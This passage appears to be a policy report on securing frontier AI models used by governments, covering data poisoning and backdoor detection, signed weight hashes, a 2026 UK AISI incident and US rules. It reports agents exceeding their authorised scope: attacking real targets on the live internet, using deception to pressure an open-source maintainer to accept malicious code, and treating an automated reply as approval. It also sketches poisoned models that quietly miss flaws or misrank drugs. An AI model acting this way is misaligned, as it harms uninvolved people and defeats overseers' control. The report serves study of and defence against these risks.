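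Developers therefore rely on automatic filters, but a good filter may only force an attacker to produce more poisoned documents. If it removes 99.9 per cent of them, the attacker needs 250,000 for 250 to get through. A filter's false alarms do less harm than those of software that monitors staff, because discarding a million harmless documents from a billion doesn't ruin anyone's career. But Banerjee and Aarne warn that many filters that work well in small experiments would discard so much good data at full scale that the model would perform worse. They also report that researchers have made poisoned data that filters miss even when set up to look for it.

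A developer can check whether its filter still works by adding harmful documents of its own and counting how many the filter catches. If the count suddenly drops, somebody may have tampered with the filter.

Banerjee suggests another search, in which the developer runs the whole data set through the trained model and watches for misbehaviour. If the data contained an ordinary trigger phrase, this might reveal both the trigger and the behaviour. The search would need a great deal of computing, and it would work only if nobody had removed the poisoned documents since training. The developer would also need some idea of what misbehaviour to look for, which Banerjee thinks may be manageable because only a few kinds are truly dangerous.

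### Signed checkpoints and hashes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. To protect it, a developer can compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that identifies the file. If anyone changes even one number in the weights, the hash changes completely. With a good modern hash function, there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer then signs the hash with a secret key, and an agency can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it.

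Suppose a developer trains a model on clean data and signs the hash of its weights. While the file is in transit to the agency, an intruder replaces it with a poisoned one. The agency computes the hash of the file it received, sees that it doesn't match the signed hash, and refuses to load the model.

If an attacker poisons the data before training, the developer unknowingly produces poisoned weights, computes their hash and signs it. The agency receives exactly those weights, so the hash it computes matches the signed one. The match shows that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, but not whether the weights were already poisoned.

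| Where someone tampers | Result of the hash check |
|---|---|
| Web pages used in pretraining | Match |
| Post-training data | Match |
| Weights after signing | Mismatch |
| Weights after signing, with a stolen signing key | Match, because the attacker can sign the new file |
| Instructions or stored memory given to the model | Match, unless the agency checks those separately |

A hash would not address the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic itself might change Claude in a new version, because Anthropic would sign that version and the hash would match.

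A stolen key is less useful if several people with separate keys must approve each release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such approval for every new deployment, along with a record of who gave it and what tests they ran. They also want operators to keep checking the hash while a model is in service, ideally through dedicated hardware, because an intruder could replace the weights after the first check. An agency with the weights on its own machines can check the hash itself, but one that uses a hosted service has to trust the company to do so because it never holds the file.

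Hashes are much harder to use during training because the weights change constantly, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. A developer could save the weights and data used at every step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. Auditors also can't easily repeat the training and compare the results, because two runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. Crude damage during training, such as random changes to the weights, should show up as a sudden drop in performance, but Banerjee suspects that some developers are moving too fast to check for this.

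The last row of the table matters more for agents than for chatbots. Matsuoka points out that an agent's memory, the documents it retrieves and its add-on programs can carry a dormant instruction while its weights remain as the developer signed them. An agency can check the add-ons and standing instructions against known hashes, but it can't do this for a memory that changes every day.

### Testing behaviour and the 2025 auditing experiment

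If a model was poisoned before the developer signed the weights, an agency has to examine the model itself. The simplest way is to ask it questions, which works better for finding sabotage and broad bias than for finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 50,000 realistic tasks, a test of 10,000 random tasks has about an 18 per cent chance of including it.

Banerjee finds a trade-off that attackers face somewhat reassuring. A backdoor that affects all American software would do great damage but would probably be noticed before release, while one that responds only to an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects little. This is less reassuring for an agency that protects a few very important systems, because an attacker who cares about one power grid does not need a backdoor that affects anything else.

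In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden goal in a model and asked four teams of auditors, who did not know what the goal was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that these teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

One failure is weak evidence that access matters. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams had to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the query-only team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which helped more. Still, the result is unsurprising, because auditors who can search the training data may find the documents that taught the model its goal, while auditors who can only ask questions have to guess what to ask.

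An agency that uses a model through a company's cloud service is in much the same position as the team that failed. Installing the weights on its own machines would improve its position, but it would still lack the training data unless the developer supplied it. (The foundation uses the experiment to argue that an auditor outside the executive branch should get this access.)

### Inspecting the weights with Microsoft's scanner

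In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that searches a model's files for backdoors and does not need to be given the trigger. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the scanner relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and on the recognisable ways a trigger changes their internal calculations. For instance, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the words it generates next become much more predictable.

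The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model in hundreds of ways that encourage it to repeat text from its training.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in that text.
3. It scores each string by how strongly it produces the internal signs of a trigger, and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds those ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

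The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 gave a fixed response to the trigger, and the scanner detected 36 of them, or 88 per cent. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

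These are good results for a difficult problem, but the test was narrow. The team had poisoned 39 of the 41 fixed-response models itself, with the same trigger and the same response, so the 88 per cent mostly measures detection of one backdoor across several model families. The 13 clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time.

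The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing what the backdoor does, but its last step requires a separate way to measure the behaviour. To judge whether code had become less secure, the researchers used a program that counts known kinds of vulnerability. An agency worried about some other behaviour would have to devise its own measure.

Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and is not a complete solution. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it might train a backdoor to be harder to find.

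*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a later paper, gives some reason to doubt that every poisoned model will repeat its poisoned training data. It reports a test with a different backdoor, triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs collected from the model related to the backdoor. The test covered the idea behind the scanner and not the full four-step procedure, but a trigger based on meaning seems less likely to leak as a fixed string of characters.

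Other researchers look inside the model for the parts that respond to a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It used the models' internal activity to distinguish these prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the parts that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off might not disable a backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which an agency would not.

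Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which an investigator knows what harmful act to look for and wants to find out when the model would do it. Their methods recovered the trigger in simple backdoored models but failed in more realistic ones. An agency can use all these tools to find some backdoors, but a clean result is weak evidence that a large model has none.

### Two hypothetical cases

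The planted behaviours in these experiments mostly produced something visible, such as gibberish or insecure code. A state might prefer a model that leaves something out. Suppose an agency checks government software with a model that normally finds 80 per cent of serious flaws. Somebody has poisoned the model so that it finds only 20 per cent of those in one supplier's products, which contain 1 per cent of all the serious flaws. Its overall success rate would fall only to 79.4 per cent, too small a drop to be noticed.

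If someone later found one of the missing flaws, the agency would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake, since it normally misses a fifth of serious flaws.

The agency could catch this by testing the model separately on each important supplier's code. It could add ten known flaws to a copy of the code and have the model look for them. A sound model would find about eight, and the chance of it finding two or fewer would be less than 1 in 10,000. A poisoned model would find about two in the affected supplier's code. With 200 suppliers, the agency would need to plant 2,000 flaws, which is a lot of work but possible. The test would miss the behaviour if it depended on something else, such as the date or the name of the network.

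In the second hypothetical case, a biodefence laboratory has 1,000 candidate drugs against a virus, ten of which would work, and time to test 50. A poisoned model puts all ten near the bottom of its ranking, so the laboratory tests 50 useless candidates and concludes that the virus is hard to treat. Laboratory tests would normally expose a bad drug that the model recommended, but they can't show that the model was wrong about drugs nobody tested.

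Testing a few rejected candidates would help little. If the laboratory used five of its 50 tests on randomly chosen rejects, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding one that works. A better check is to hide some drugs already known to work among the candidates and see where the model ranks them. This is possible only for viruses that have a treatment, so it would be least useful for the new threats that biodefence laboratories most want to prepare for.

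In both cases, the agency could give the same task to a model from another developer and investigate where the two disagree. Banerjee and Aarne recommend buying from several developers for this reason. Comparing models is a good defence against an insider at one company, who could not easily poison the other company's model. It is weaker against poisoned web pages, because developers collect much of the same public text, so both models could have learned the same blind spot.

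## Unauthorised actions by models in UK government cyber tests

A model can exceed its instructions even if nobody has poisoned it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations outside the test. Nobody had told them to, and nothing suggests anyone had planted the behaviour.

### The July 2026 runs

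AISI asked the agents to break into a simulated network, called a cyber range, and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared an older range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

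Between 25 and 28 July, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. That is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do so, because the runs affected each other. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and used things that earlier ones had left in public. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its model had reused access left by another company's agent.

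In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used deception to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. AISI had little reason to exaggerate its own failure but some reason to understate the harm, so its finding of no harm deserves more caution. It said it intended to have METR, an independent testing organisation, review the incident.

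AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI had opened the connection they used, so they did not have to break out of their sealed environment. Outside government, OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that month while looking for the answers to a test, Fortune (2026) reported.

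### Why the agents went out of scope

The agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and named several systems they could not. According to OpenAI, the instructions did not specify what the agents could do with the internet connection. A human tester would have understood that having the connection did not give them permission to deceive strangers, and AISI had assumed that a model trained to behave well would understand this too.

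AISI had also made a mistake in some instructions, which led agents to conclude wrongly that they could not succeed within the rules. A nearly impossible task probably makes a model more likely to try forbidden methods, but that can't be the only cause, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

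In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation for AISI to study whether Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real people for part of the exercise. As in July, the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

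The model was correct to conclude that the targets in these repeat tests were simulated, but it had reached the same conclusion about real people in July. If its conclusion doesn't depend on the evidence, an agency can't rely on a clearer briefing to correct it.

In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the July attempt many times from one point in the record. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent applies only to an agent that has already reached that point, so it is much higher than the rate for new runs. The gap between the models is more informative, though the other three were continuing work that Mythos 5 had started. It suggests that an agency can reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different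 model. An agency can't remove the risk this way, however, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other developers.

### The September simulation

AISI next tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, this time with every internet target simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on other targets.

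Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is an improvement only if the request reaches a supervisor who can refuse it.

By contrast, in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get round controls or take other unauthorised actions. OpenAI sells the model, but both results could easily be right, because an agent sorting invoices seldom gets closer to its goal by breaking into something, whereas in a cyber test breaking in is the goal. A health ministry that wants help with its correspondence should therefore give more weight to OpenAI's result, and an agency that hacks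 foreign networks should give more to AISI's.

### What the test conditions do to the evidence

AISI had disabled the classifiers in both tests, and the public cannot get the models without them. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore very limited evidence about the risk from an ordinary customer's account.

It says more about an agency's, because AISI's test conditions were fairly close to the reduced-safeguard access that a team conducting offensive operations needs.

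AISI considers the use of a simulation the main limitation of the September results. A model that notices signs of a simulation may attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, which would make the danger look greater than it is, or behave better because it has detected a test, which would make the danger look smaller. We can't tell which happened from Mythos 5's stated reasoning, because it gave invalid reasons for its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

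The July incident is the best check on the simulated results because it involved the real internet and real people. It shows that such behaviour can happen outside a simulation, but 10 runs in one unusual test can't show how often it would happen in an agency's daily work.

An agency would have to discount the September figure very heavily to justify ignoring it. If the true rate in real operations were a hundredth of what AISI measured, or about 0.29 per cent, an agency that ran 500 independent operations would still have a 77 per cent chance of at least one unauthorised attack.

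Such an attack is also becoming more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No security staff defended the network, so the result does not show that the models could beat an alert human team.

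### Who answers for an out-of-scope action

A government normally authorises a cyber operation against a particular network for a particular purpose. An agent that exceeds the authorisation might damage a hospital that runs the same software as the target, or a company in an uninvolved country. This can happen without AI, as when Russia's NotPetya attack spread beyond Ukraine. But an agent might also deliberately attack an outsider whose software offers a way to the target. Open-source software has users all over the world, so one such attack could affect dozens of countries.

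The usual starting point for deciding who is responsible is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often cite them. Under these articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 7 attributes the acts of state bodies and officials to the state even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

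The drafters were thinking of soldiers and police officers, and a model is neither an official nor a legal person. The simplest approach is to treat it as equipment. The analysts who launch the agent are officials, so the launch is an act of the state, and a government could hardly escape responsibility by saying that its equipment chose the wrong target. AISI is part of a government department. If the July attack had succeeded and harmed systems abroad, the countries affected would have had good reason to complain to the UK government, even if they also blamed Anthropic.

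A state can use an unforeseen event beyond its control as a defence, but not if it had assumed the risk of that event. Now that AISI has published its results, a government that gives a similar agent an open connection would struggle to argue that the outcome was unforeseen.

It is much less clear whether an agent's stray intrusion breaches a state's obligations under international law. France holds that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while the British government has argued since 2018 that sovereignty alone creates no such rule for cyber operations. States would disagree far less if the agent cut off a city's electricity. In wartime, attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and using a tool known to pick its own targets seems unlikely to satisfy that duty without strong outside limits.

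An agent can also attack the wrong target by mistake. OpenAI described a separate test in which the security firm Irregular told models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and one model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. If a military agent made this mistake, the victim's government would see an intrusion from another state and could not easily tell that it was an accident. The responsible government might be reluctant to explain, because doing so would reveal the operation it had authorised.

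### Apollo Research's insider argument

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies should treat the models they deploy as possible insider threats. They wrote the memo for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, and one co-author is from the AI Policy Network.

The US government's definition of an insider threat has two elements: authorised access, and use of that access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". Models increasingly have such access. The Pentagon has put them on classified networks. Its shared platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, whose agents may work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. In research settings, models have disclosed information without permission, sabotaged tasks and tried to avoid oversight. Both elements are therefore present,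 but many of the government's rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover models.

The memo proposes adapting the measures agencies already use with staff. Agencies would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring miss a problem. They would also define in advance what behaviour disqualifies a model from access.

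The argument is strong partly because the definition includes unwitting harm, so an agency does not have to decide whether a model can intend anything. Its weakest point is the evidence of misbehaviour, which comes mostly from experiments designed to provoke it. Pistillo and colleagues concede that this evidence does not show how models behave in ordinary use. The July incident helps their case because AISI had not set out to provoke the behaviour. But they go too far in calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff.

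### Where a model differs from a human insider

Most of what keeps cleared staff honest has no effect on a model. Investigators can't look into a model's debts or foreign contacts, because it has none. Testing is the nearest substitute, but a model may behave differently under test, and the agency has to retest every new version. Joshua Schulte's 40-year sentence may deter another CIA programmer, but a model has no career or freedom to lose. Developers can train a model to avoid certain behaviour, but this is closer to shaping its character than to threatening it with punishment.

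No one can prosecute a model, and there may be no person to charge either. Hacking offences commonly require that the person knew the access was unauthorised, and an analyst who launched an agent in good faith would probably not meet that requirement. An agency should therefore name an official to answer for each agent's actions, or no one will have a personal reason to limit them.

The July agents also differed in motive. They were pursuing the task AISI had set them, so they resembled overzealous employees more than traitors. The useful warning sign would be an agent that keeps trying after repeated failures.

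Another difference is that an agency may run thousands of copies of the same model at once. A two-person rule gives little protection if the second "person" is another copy, since both may make the same bad judgement. Copies can also build on each other's misconduct, as some of the July agents did.

In other ways a model is easier to control than a person. Anthropic could put Mythos 5 back in roughly the same situation a hundred times to see what it would do, which nobody could do with Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax case. An agency can also stop an AI agent on weak evidence without ruining anyone's career.

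Alarms may be more reliable for AI agents than for staff. Even monitoring software with a 1 per cent error rate mostly flags innocent staff, because few employees are wrongdoers. In July, AISI's agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs. If the same software monitored agents that did so at that rate, about 90 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. At a more realistic rate of one run in 1,000, only about 9 per cent would be genuine, but each false alarm would only pause a task.

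### Containment and what AISI changed

The usual ways to contain an agent are to isolate its network, give it narrow credentials and require human approval for certain actions. None of these measures depends on the model behaving well.

Isolation would have prevented all 19 of the July actions. It suits tests and defensive work, where the agency can copy the software onto a closed network and bring in the tools the agent needs. An offensive operation has to reach somebody else's network, so the most the agency can do is allow connections to a short list of addresses and block all others. The list has to be enforced outside the model, because Astra sometimes ignored a written list.

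Narrow credentials, which expire with the task, limit the damage an agent can do by misusing them. They would not have been enough in July, when agents used access that nobody at AISI had given them, so they work best with network limits.

Humans can't approve every step an agent takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the December test lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, far more text than a supervisor could read. As with the two-person rule, an agency should reserve approval for a few serious actions, such as contacting a person or publishing code. A human has to give the approval, and the agent should stop if nobody answers. AISI's automatic reply in September showed the risk of letting an agent continue without a human's answer.

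After the July incident, AISI said it would build detailed network controls into its cyber ranges and require staff to justify internet access each time. It also promised monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It began auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. By late October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* says that AISI decided to run future tests without internet access, although AISI's August statement left room for exceptions.

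These changes make a repetition much less likely, but people can still make mistakes when they set up the isolation. Irregular believed its tests were isolated. In AISI's December test, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position inside the simulated network than AISI had intended. An agency should therefore have someone who did not build the closed network try to get out of it before putting an agent inside.

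## United States rules on government use of frontier models

After the July incident, AISI wrote stricter rules for itself. American agencies that use frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available) also work mostly under rules that the executive branch wrote for itself and can withdraw. Congress has begun to set requirements for the Pentagon, but so far most of them only require it to write a policy.

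### The October 2024 framework and its replacement

The most detailed public rules have almost certainly lapsed. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which identified prohibited and "high-impact" uses of AI in defence and intelligence. Under these rules, agencies could not use AI to violate constitutional rights or automate the deployment of nuclear weapons (Stars and Stripes, 2024).

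High-impact uses remained legal under extra conditions. These uses included work on sensitive biological materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon, and malicious software that lets an AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that could make it spread or damage infrastructure. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in a realistic setting, train its operators and arrange human oversight, according to the legal information service DataGuidance. It also had to inventory its high-impact uses every year and set up an AI governance board. The agency's own officials did nearly all the checking, and its chief AI officer could waive a requirement.

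President Trump replaced these arrangements on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the framework, but the framework fits "associated guidance" better than any other document. Procedures that agencies wrote under the framework may remain in force until each agency revises them.

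Observers disagree about the new memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as part of a more cautious, custodial approach to AI. The privacy group EPIC objects that it gives agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights in practice. Both have a point, because the memorandum sets strict rules for suppliers but is much vaguer about what agencies themselves may do.

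Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude Gov, as the California judge described it, would already meet this requirement, but the version of Mythos 5 that the NSA reportedly lost a week later would not, although Anthropic was responding to the government's own export-control letter. The requirement protects analysts from losing a model in the middle of an operation, but it also prevents a developer that learns of serious misuse from switching the model off without approval.

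If a supplier repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the government to turn the memorandum's general principles into contract terms.

For the agencies, the memorandum bans censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for compliance. It doesn't list high-impact uses or mention biology. More detailed rules were to follow. Officials had until 3 September to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and until 3 October to submit baseline security practices and standard testing methods for review. It is unclear whether they met either deadline.

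### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a January 2026 memo. He wanted the department to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, which led to the dispute with Anthropic. He also said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't quite do what their users intend.

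The strategy is an order to the department's staff and applies to suppliers only through their contracts. It mostly sets targets for speed and leaves security to other rules. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which makes some of those rules easier to set aside. Thirty days is very little time to look for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Hegseth told the department's branches to open their data to AI projects and to justify any refusal quickly. This makes models more useful, but it also makes it harder to keep data in need-to-know compartments. An official who wants to keep a database of unpatched flaws away from a shared model now has to justify that decision.

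### What Congress has required

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains the strongest public requirements on the security of military AI. The Pentagon's board cannot waive them because they are in an act of Congress.

The act gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on protecting AI systems. The policy must cover tampering, model theft, data leaks, jailbreaks and attacks through suppliers, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Another section requires a security framework for contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department. The framework covers poisoned data, theft of weights and insider threats. These are much the same dangers as in the Mythos breach and the poisoning experiments. A third section creates a team to assess the department's models, with a common method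 due by June 2027 and assessments of the major systems due by January 2028.

The contractor framework could become the easiest of these rules to enforce. Once the Pentagon writes it into procurement rules, a company that breaks it can lose its contract, and one that lies about complying risks a fraud claim. Until then, the framework gives contractors no new duties. The Pentagon's own policy relies on the Pentagon to enforce it. The Pentagon must report to Congress but faces no fixed penalty if the policy is poor.

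Congress can put personal pressure on officials. For example, the Senate's defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 would restrict travel by some officials until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

The House passed its own 2027 defence policy bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. It would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The provision would require a record if an American military agent did what AISI's agents did in July. The bill would also speed up security approval for new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

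The Senate committee took a different approach. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes a plan for agents throughout the department and a single process for managing cybersecurity risk across the armed services. A common process would help an agency that receives a model another service has approved, because the agency would know what the approval meant.

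None of this was law in early December. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 4 December) reported that negotiators expected to release the combined bill within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so it will probably pass this one, but the final text could change or omit the AI provisions.

### The June 2026 executive order and the NSA's part in it

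The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the order that Trump signed on 2 June, three days before the memorandum. It deals with models before their release and gives the NSA a central part. The order sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, develop a classified set of tests for a model's cyber abilities.
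2. A developer can ask the government to assess a model it is still working on.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners, so that they can strengthen important systems early.

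The 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If the order had applied to Mythos, the government could have had it for a month before the companies in Project Glasswing did. The order doesn't specify what officials should do if the model looks dangerous. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order gives no detail on safety testing.

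A developer can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, nevertheless calls the arrangement voluntary only "in form", because it creates secret benchmarks and a government-managed review period. The export-control letter supports this reading. The administration sent it ten days after the order, when Anthropic had not paused a release as requested, which gives other developers a reason to comply with similar requests.

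In August the White House told developers that the scheme would exclude models with publicly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. This exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds, because only a test before release can prevent harm from an open model.

The order also does not cover biology. A model that could help experts make a new pathogen would count as a covered frontier model only if it was also good at hacking. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) partly fills this gap through separate agreements to test models for national security risks. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI can work in classified settings, and developers give it versions of their models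 with reduced safeguards.

Nobody has said publicly how far the NSA's scheme has progressed. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in late August that it was talking to developers, but did not confirm that any had handed over an unreleased model. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on 6 December that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but named neither the models nor his sources. If he is right, either the testing has become much less voluntary than the order suggests, or the government is doing it under some other authority.

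### When the tester also wants the model

The NSA decides whether models are dangerous and is also a customer for them. Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov, this access could range from a service that the company hosts to a copy on government machines. ExecutiveGov presents the talks as a way for the agency to get the best technology faster.

The same people may both deploy AI models for the government and help protect the companies that develop them. General Joshua Rudd leads the NSA and Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations. In the spring he set up a task force spanning both organizations to put commercial models on top-secret networks. The NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, according to unnamed Politico sources cited in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret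 networks*. The center also has a role in NSPM-11's plans for protecting developers, which include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting their staff.

The practical case for using the NSA is strong. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models, and its analysts know how foreign services break into networks. CAISI has less expertise and fewer staff. In Gold (2026), *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji said CAISI lacks the big companies' technical staff and computing power. Using an independent tester would not be an improvement if it missed the danger.

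The NSA both tests models and gathers intelligence, which gives it mixed incentives when a test finds a flaw. If a new model finds a serious flaw in a common operating system during its 30 days with the agency, a tester would report it to the manufacturer, while an intelligence analyst might prefer to keep it secret. Given how quickly Mythos found flaws, 30 days is long enough for this to happen often. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process should cover any flaw the government finds this way, but its board meets monthly, which delays decisions.

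The order also created a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. Officials could send it everything the tests reveal, but the order doesn't require them to.

The same problem arises if the NSA discovers a way around a model's safeguards. The developer needs to know, but the agency might want to use the method against a foreign ministry that runs the same model. The agency could also be too lenient with a model its own operators are waiting for, or too keen to delay the release of one that would help its rivals. The order allows conditions on how the government uses a model during the test. A developer could ask for a term that forbids using the model in operations, but it would have no way to check whether the agency complied on a classified network.

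The United States has debated before whether one agency should handle both offense and defense. In 2013, after Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. One reason people distrusted the NSA was a random-number generator in a federal encryption standard, which many cryptographers believed the agency had deliberately weakened. Obama did not split the agency, and in 2016 the NSA integrated its offensive and defensive branches more closely.

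The encryption scare of late 2026 reflects better on the NSA. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this work and the NSA then published a warning and guidance on safer encryption sooner than the companies had expected. An agency that cared only about reading other people's messages might have kept quiet. However, this weakness threatened American systems as much as foreign ones, and the companies already knew about it. The NSA would face a harder decision about disclosing a flaw that mostly affected foreign targets and that only it had seen.

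### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the White House now calls super intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of control each company promises. Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from unintentionally hacking anything. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor checks again, and a board committee receives the reports.

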